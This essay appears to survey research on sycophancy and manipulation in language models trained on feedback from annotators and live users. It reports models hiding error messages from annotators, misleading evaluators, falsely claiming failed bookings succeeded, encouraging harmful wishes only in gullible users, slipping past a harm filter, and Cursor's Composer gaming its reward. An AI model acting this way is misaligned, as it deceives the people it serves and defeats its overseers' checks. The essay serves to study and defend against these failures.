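When people on X switched the algorithm on in 2023, their engagement rose and their political attitudes shifted to the right, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other. The algorithm also showed people more entertainment, which alone could explain the increase in engagement. The rightward shift could be a by-product of promoting popular posts or of choices by the company's owner and staff.

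A platform could test the claim directly, along the lines of Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. It would train two recommenders on the same logs, the first with credit for later engagement and the second without, and randomly assign users to them. After some months it would move everyone to the same feed and compare what the two groups click on and say they want. If the first group's tastes had moved further, towards content that earns the platform more, and the two recommenders had differed most in the posts that caused the shift, that would be strong evidence of learned influence. Outside researchers can't run this experiment with a browser extension, because they can reorder a feed but can't retrain the system behind it.

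## Training on the judgements of paid annotators

A video app serves the same person repeatedly, so it can get more clicks by changing that person's tastes. A paid annotator compares a chatbot's replies for an afternoon and has usually finished by the time the developer trains the model on those choices. This delay determines much of the behaviour that RLHF encourages.

### One round of RLHF

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how long it is. One reply gives the length and agrees about the Moon, while another corrects the user. An annotator reads both and picks one. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model $\hat r$ whose scores predict them. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that annotators prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

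$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))}}$$

If annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the two scores must differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that this training would ideally reach:

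$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward. Suppose the base model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than every correction. Agreement rises to 39% with $\beta = 1$ and to 76% with $\beta = 5$, where training has turned a mild preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the model.

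Annotators do not see the system's replies during this training, so a reply that would make an annotator less demanding next week earns no extra reward. This removes the incentive to shape the overseer, except within a single reply. The system can still exploit the overseer without further contact, because the reward model has already learned the annotators' weaknesses along with their good judgement.

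### Fresh labels and longer conversations

When a developer closes the loop by collecting new comparisons, some annotators may be the same people as before, and months of reading confident answers without sources may have lowered their standards. The developer then trains the next reward model on their new choices. As with the study app, the next version adapts to people the system has changed, but no training step favours a reply because of the change it caused.

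An outer loop could add an incentive to change the annotators. Suppose a company gives each of several training recipes its own team of annotators and, after a year, keeps the recipe with the highest approval. A recipe whose models had made their annotators easier to please would have an advantage, even though every training run used a frozen reward model.

A model can also gain a reason to change annotators when they hold long conversations with it. If someone exchanges twenty messages with a chatbot and then rates the conversation, the third message can affect the rating by changing the person's mood or beliefs. That message gets credit for the rating if the developer lets the model conduct whole conversations, with a real or simulated partner, and rewards every message by the final rating, but not if the developer trains single replies to fixed conversation histories.

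It also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. The clicks used in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also came from people rating replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the prompt's author produce more sycophancy than ratings from an independent annotator, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer the reply that shares it. An independent annotator may still favour agreement, for example because it sounds kinder.

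### What annotators reward

The best-known evidence that annotators favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants that developers have long since replaced. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human preferences could explain this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that annotators had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, and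 truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, though no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored above the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below them 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test measured how annotators respond to highly skilled flattery.

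Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes during reinforcement learning against that reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can rise or fall depending on whether agreeing replies outscore corrections on the particular prompt. They took many prompts containing a false belief, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy rarer. Training with a single reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some prompts and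 less so on others.

Strong optimisation can make a model agree more even when corrections have the higher average score, because its effect depends on the highest-scoring replies. Suppose annotators compare ten equally common agreeing replies with a single correction. They choose each of the first nine over the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, 5% of the time. The tenth lowers the average score for agreement below the correction's, so very light training makes the model agree less. Stronger training soon eliminates the absurd reply and makes the other nine more common. If the model started out agreeing 30% of the time, it agrees 51% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

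### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that their model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Researchers can now examine the earlier stages of training because some developers publish a copy of the model after each one. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows.

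*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy in three open models. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pushback | Agrees with the user's opinion | Flatters or indulges someone seeking advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
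| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers and did not involve annotators. The finished models agreed with the user's opinion 92–94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and abandoned correct answers in 43–68% of cases.

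*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy start at different stages of training. The study gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards, but every version trained further gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions abandoned strongly preferred answers about as often as barely preferred ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing new evidence.

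The two studies seem to disagree about base models, which scored 59–78% on Yang and colleagues' pushback test, but their tests differed. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection with no reason given. Initial certainty also matters, because a model changes its answer only if the user's push exceeds its initial preference for that answer over the alternatives. Later training makes models more certain, so they can change fewer answers even when the pull towards the user is equally strong.

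These results weaken the claim that annotators' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, but they don't rule out that those preferences contribute to it. In all three of Yang and colleagues' model families, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning text also came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, so annotators' preference for agreement could reach a new model through that text before its own preference training begins. The three models are also small, and they learned directly from comparisons instead of from a separate reward model.

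All these scores measure what models write. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't test how people perceive the responses. An answer scored as indulgent may seem tactful to its reader, or so obviously flattering that it has no effect.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train one model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

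For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated a hurried annotator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as well as people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

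People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training, although it was hardly more often correct. Their error rate in judging it rose from 43% to 59% with the first reward model, from 41% to 48% with the Chatbot Arena one, and from 31% to 46% on programs. They also approved far more of the wrong work, including 70% of wrong answers with the Chatbot Arena reward model, up from 47%.

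The question-answering model invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. None of the evaluators' judgements during the study went back into training. If the result is right, exploitation doesn't require a closed loop, because a model can learn from a frozen reward how to mislead people it has never interacted with.

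Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present, but Wen and colleagues' figures are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF leads models to pursue it.

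### Annotators who see only the log

An annotator who judges an AI agent often sees only a summary or log of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on these judgements can go wrong even if annotators are consistent and the developer has unlimited comparisons.

In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The agent gets 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails and 1 more if it hides the error message. If the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the annotator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

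Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time and the annotator thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure. The annotator then values a silent log at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$ points. Trying CUDA with errors hidden looks worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 5.7$, although its true value is only 3. The table compares this case with one where the installation rarely works and the annotator is very suspicious.

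| What the agent does after installing the drivers | 50% success, 10% suspicion: true value | Apparent value | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better by making the annotator overestimate it more. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts a nearly hopeless installation in full view. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

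The paper's theorem covers settings where the same events always produce the same log. If the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look as good, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. Making annotators more suspicious therefore isn't a general remedy. In the first case, visible errors would score higher only if the annotator thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely, and that much suspicion causes the second failure when success is unlikely.

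An annotator's suspicion could change over many rounds of training. Discovering a hidden failure will make them less trusting of logs that show no errors, but if they never discover one, they may come to trust such logs more and rate behavior that hides errors even higher.

Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm information about what the annotator could and couldn't see. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, once by luck. It didn't in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the annotator would value those two outcomes separately.

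### Judging after the consequences

Annotators rate a conversation before they can see its consequences. A shopper who believes a chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K resolution will probably rate the conversation highly and discover the truth only at home. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters simulated consequences before they judge the conversation. After the chatbot has advised a customer and the customer has decided, a *world model* simulates what happens next.

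The difference lies in whose belief about the world determines the rating. With $s$ as the state of the world after the conversation, ordinary feedback estimates the value of the advice as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z^{H})}\left[\,EU(s, z^{H})\,\right]$$

where $b$ is the person's own belief, which the chatbot can distort, and $EU$ is the expected benefit to them. Hindsight simulation replaces that belief with the world model's:

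$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W})}\left[\,EU(s, z^{H})\,\right]$$

The world model's internal state $z^{W}$ doesn't include the conversation, so a false claim that the simulated television has 8K resolution can't change its actual resolution. The claim can still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the purchase now leads to a low rating.

The method feeds consequences back into training without letting the model act on real people. In the experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and raters and simulated the purchases and their outcomes, so the chatbot could not gain from changing a real shopper's tastes. That protection depends on what the simulation contains. Each simulated customer had a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution. If the chatbot could talk simulated customers out of their requirements, and their later ratings reflected the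 new ones, training could again favour changing what people want.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants knew which feature they needed but had to ask the chatbot whether each product had it. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and buyers rated it again after learning whether their product had the feature. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

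| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have found the two chatbots equally good. The study is a strong demonstration for a narrow task, in which participants chose from prepared questions, received answers generated in advance, and made hypothetical purchases. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't show whether a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good product.

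An inaccurate simulation makes the training less useful, but it doesn't restore the incentive to deceive the customer about outcomes, because the chatbot's words don't cause the errors. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small assistant's own model, true utility in simulated tests fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. Consistent errors would be more dangerous. If one brand's televisions never break in the simulation, training will favour recommending that brand, and the chatbot will exploit the simulator's weakness as it might otherwise have exploited an annotator's.

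The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after $N$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If those differ by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A television that fails the day after the simulation ends counts as a good purchase. And if a developer lets the world model read the conversation to make its outcomes more realistic, the chatbot's false claims can turn into simulated facts, which restores the incentive to make them.

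## Training on the reactions of live users

A paid annotator usually judges replies to a stranger's question, and the model that wrote the replies has no information about the annotator. When a company trains on its users' reactions, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The prompt may show that this person is lonely, proud of a business plan or easily persuaded, and the model can learn to link those clues to the replies such people rate highly.

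*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that users' ratings are easier to exploit than annotators' ratings. A model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter one kind of user and stay frank with another, whereas a model that can't tell its annotators apart can learn only the tricks that work on average across all of them.

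Users also return, and they bring to each new version any beliefs and habits they picked up from the last one. The system can therefore shape the people who rate it, but training doesn't automatically reward it for doing so. If training credits each reply only with the user's reaction to that reply, a remark that lowers someone's standards gets no credit for their later approval. It can get credit if the company also rewards return visits or chooses between versions by how often people come back.

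### What thumbs did to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

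Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward can reverse a model's behaviour, even if every signal still favours the same replies. Suppose the main signal rates an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while a signal based on clicks rates the flattering reply three points higher. If clicks carry a tenth of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the honest reply scores 0.6 points higher overall, but if clicks carry three-tenths, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher.

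OpenAI had used such signals before the update. A *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describes an approach that staff called "local user preference optimization". According to passages quoted in a reader's notes on the article, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

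*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the April version. Engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far to keep conversations going and validate people. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

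OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after HH was released, and the company decided within two days to withdraw it. The A/B test had missed what these users noticed, possibly because each person in the test judged only their own conversations. Someone who hears that their business idea is brilliant may be pleased until they learn that the chatbot also told a stranger that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

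The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was less flattering but still sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default.

The incident is strong evidence that training on live reactions can exploit users' existing liking for praise. OpenAI didn't show that HH gained approval by changing what users wanted, so the incident isn't evidence of shaping.

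OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and by allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. This weighting could discourage flattery that people later regret, as a longer horizon discouraged clickbait in Carroll and colleagues' example. It could also reward a model for changing what satisfies people, because the change would have more time to raise their satisfaction.

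### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta turned these hearts into a reward.

The researchers took a million examples from real conversations, chosen so that 10% of the replies had received a heart. They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. Across ten earlier chat models that Meta hadn't trained for hearts, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

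The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Meta tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
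|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both weights. The larger increase in hearts is well established, but the smaller increase has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

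The trained models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart to give a conversation a friendly end, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the model repeatedly said goodbye.

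The premature goodbyes result from a training horizon of one reply. Suppose a farewell has a 0.2% chance of a heart and ends the conversation, while an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance and leads to five more replies with the same chance. Training on single replies favours the farewell, even though the ordinary reply would bring three times as many hearts over the whole conversation. A longer horizon would therefore discourage needless goodbyes, but it would also reward keeping people talking, which was one of the faults OpenAI's testers found in HH. Han and colleagues suggest user retention as a signal for future work.

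They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts makes them stay, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return.

P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, which people seldom reward with a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Like the GPT-4o update, the hearts experiment shows exploitation, because the model gained reward from people's existing habit of marking a pleasant ending with a heart. Meta didn't measure whether people's habits changed.

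### New weights every five hours

Cursor's code editor closes the loop much faster. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the user accepts or ignores each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple scheme. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

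$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent whenever it expects less than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated, but it has the same purpose. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mainly learned to leave out the ones people would reject.

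Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for developers. Each cycle takes five hours, including tests before release. This short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Data from an older version would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

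Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores. The first involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training discouraged valid attempts that failed but not invalid calls. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

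The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Clarifying questions are often useful, as silence is in autocomplete, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

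Both evasions exploited the software that converted users' behaviour into reward, and did not require a user to misjudge anything. They show that a model can learn to exploit gaps in its reward system during live training, but they do not show that Composer exploited or shaped its users.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and notice when it doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat effectively alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

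This is a good argument for code, which often fails visibly, and where an edit's survival in a project is better evidence than whether someone liked it at first. But as Cursor acknowledges, it depends on the reward capturing what users want. Live users exposed the problem with HH within days through public complaints, while the clicks and return visits that OpenAI was measuring had favoured the flattery. Even at Cursor, users' reactions didn't correct the needless questions by themselves, because engineers had to notice a falling number and decide that it was bad.

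### A/B tests as an outer loop

A company can train on single replies and still select for effects that take a week to appear. Meta did this with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of them tested after the public launch in July 2024.

The developers based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences and used reinforcement learning to improve single replies to fixed conversation histories. They also used users' behaviour to select training examples. One model estimated the chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another estimated the chance of a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues leave open how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning itself.

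The outer loop measured effects over a longer period. For each test, Meta usually gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, then compared them over seven days. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured the total engagement of those who used them at all. If a version made someone fonder of a character on Monday, the messages they sent on Thursday could count in its favor. Seven of the eight versions increased both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

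Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high rate, the reward model based on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's. The reward model based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The model had learned to score higher with the reward model without engaging real users more, and it had begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

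An A/B test can catch a model that exploits the reward model, because live users don't share all of the reward model's mistakes. But if the test counts users' engagement as success, it can't catch a model that exploits the users, which is why HH passed its A/B test.

Outer loops like these select much more weakly than the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, far too little to construct an elaborate strategy for changing people. But the choice can preserve a strategy that training has already produced, and engineers can then push further in the same direction, as OpenAI's engineers did after GPT-4o proved popular. Business targets determine what this process selects for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising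 daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Ordinary A/B tests are also poor at detecting gradual changes in users, because both groups arrive with the same history. If a year of agreeable chatbots had made everyone less tolerant of criticism, each new test would compare two equally changed groups. The more agreeable version would win more easily than it would have a year earlier, and the company would see this only as an improvement to its product.

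### Training against users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues studied how extreme the effects of this kind of training could be, using simulated users to avoid risking harm to real ones. They built four settings in which some or all of the users gave high ratings for bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage it |
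| Help with bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. It behaved well at first in most settings. In each round, it talked to a new set of simulated users, and another language model generated their feedback. The researchers kept the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They used these to update the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only examples marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then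 used the updated model in the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. No one had shown the model how to manipulate people. Random variation in its replies occasionally produced a slightly more indulgent answer. The simulated users rated it highly, so training made such answers more common.

#### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging self-destructive behaviour, so the researchers made only some of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that they did reward it. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

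Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did so after explicit mentions of gullibility were removed from the user descriptions.

Training favours this targeting because it raises the average rating, even if only slightly. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and that encouraging a harmful wish gains one point with each of them and loses one with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.02. A company that looks at averages could easily miss the harmful behaviour, because the model behaves well with 98% of people.

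#### Remedies that hid the problem

The researchers added safety examples from two public datasets during training, but this did little to prevent the harm. Even when these examples made up 75% of the mix, the model still learned to encourage harmful wishes. The added data did improve its scores on standard safety tests, so the scores overstated how much its behavior had improved.

Filtering helped more. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general prompt, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried training the chatbot on vetoed conversations as bad examples. None of these was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter changed the kind of harm. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, a lie users would eventually have discovered. Instead, after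 a booking failed, it learned to give the user doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This raised the rating and got past the filter.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed obviously harmful conversations, but the model learned plainly harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The judge used for filtering could detect this behaviour afterwards, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, so developers could not have relied on it as a final check.

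Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect, even for models trained only on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. General test questions don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour. Developers can look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to them.

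The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered, which it had never done during training. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes based on a misreading of the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They don't treat it as proof that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

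#### Exploiting or shaping

Williams and colleagues describe what their models learned as gaming feedback rather than "tampering", a word they think suits deeper and more lasting changes to people's preferences. The therapy and political models exploited users who already wanted encouragement or agreement, and the model that falsely claimed a successful booking exploited what the user couldn't see.

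Two other behaviours were forms of shaping that lasted for one conversation with a simulated user. The advice model changed what undecided users did and then benefited from their better mood, and the booking model made users less keen on a trip they had wanted. The researchers admit that the advice setting was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always led to a good experience in the short term.

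Conversations in the main experiments had at most two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond its level at one or two steps. We can learn little about longer horizons from this, because the method wasn't good enough to optimise over them. The models were also small. The results held for Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but companies train far larger ones, which might find more effective strategies or retain more of their safety training.

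The experiments don't measure how common gameable users are, because the researchers decided how many to include. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of people. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study of people judging answers and programs as evidence that similar effects occur with humans, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in that study's code, which weakens the evidence. The simulation is convincing evidence that training can find and target a small exploitable group if one exists. How often such targeting happens in commercial products is an open question.

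### Learning from what users write next

Most users never press a feedback button, but many reply to the model's response. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify messages from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with a correction or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. A correction is also more informative than a thumbs-down, because the user usually says what was wrong.

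The method, called RLHI, learns from users' conversations in two ways. When a user asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier answer, and training teaches it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For messages without such feedback, the model writes 64 candidate answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a "persona", a summary of that user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

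Both versions made the model better at following instructions and adapting to individuals. In a small study, ten people preferred its answers to those of the original model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Without filtering, the rewrites brought only a small improvement.

The experiments measured quality and personalisation but didn't test whether the model influenced its users. The conversations came from logs, so no new answer could affect the person who had written the messages. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains if a deployed model learns continually from its own conversations, but this would create two risks. The persona would give the model the sort of information about individuals that made targeting possible in Williams and colleagues' simulation. And if past answers had changed what someone wants, the persona would record the new preference as a goal without recording where it came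 from.

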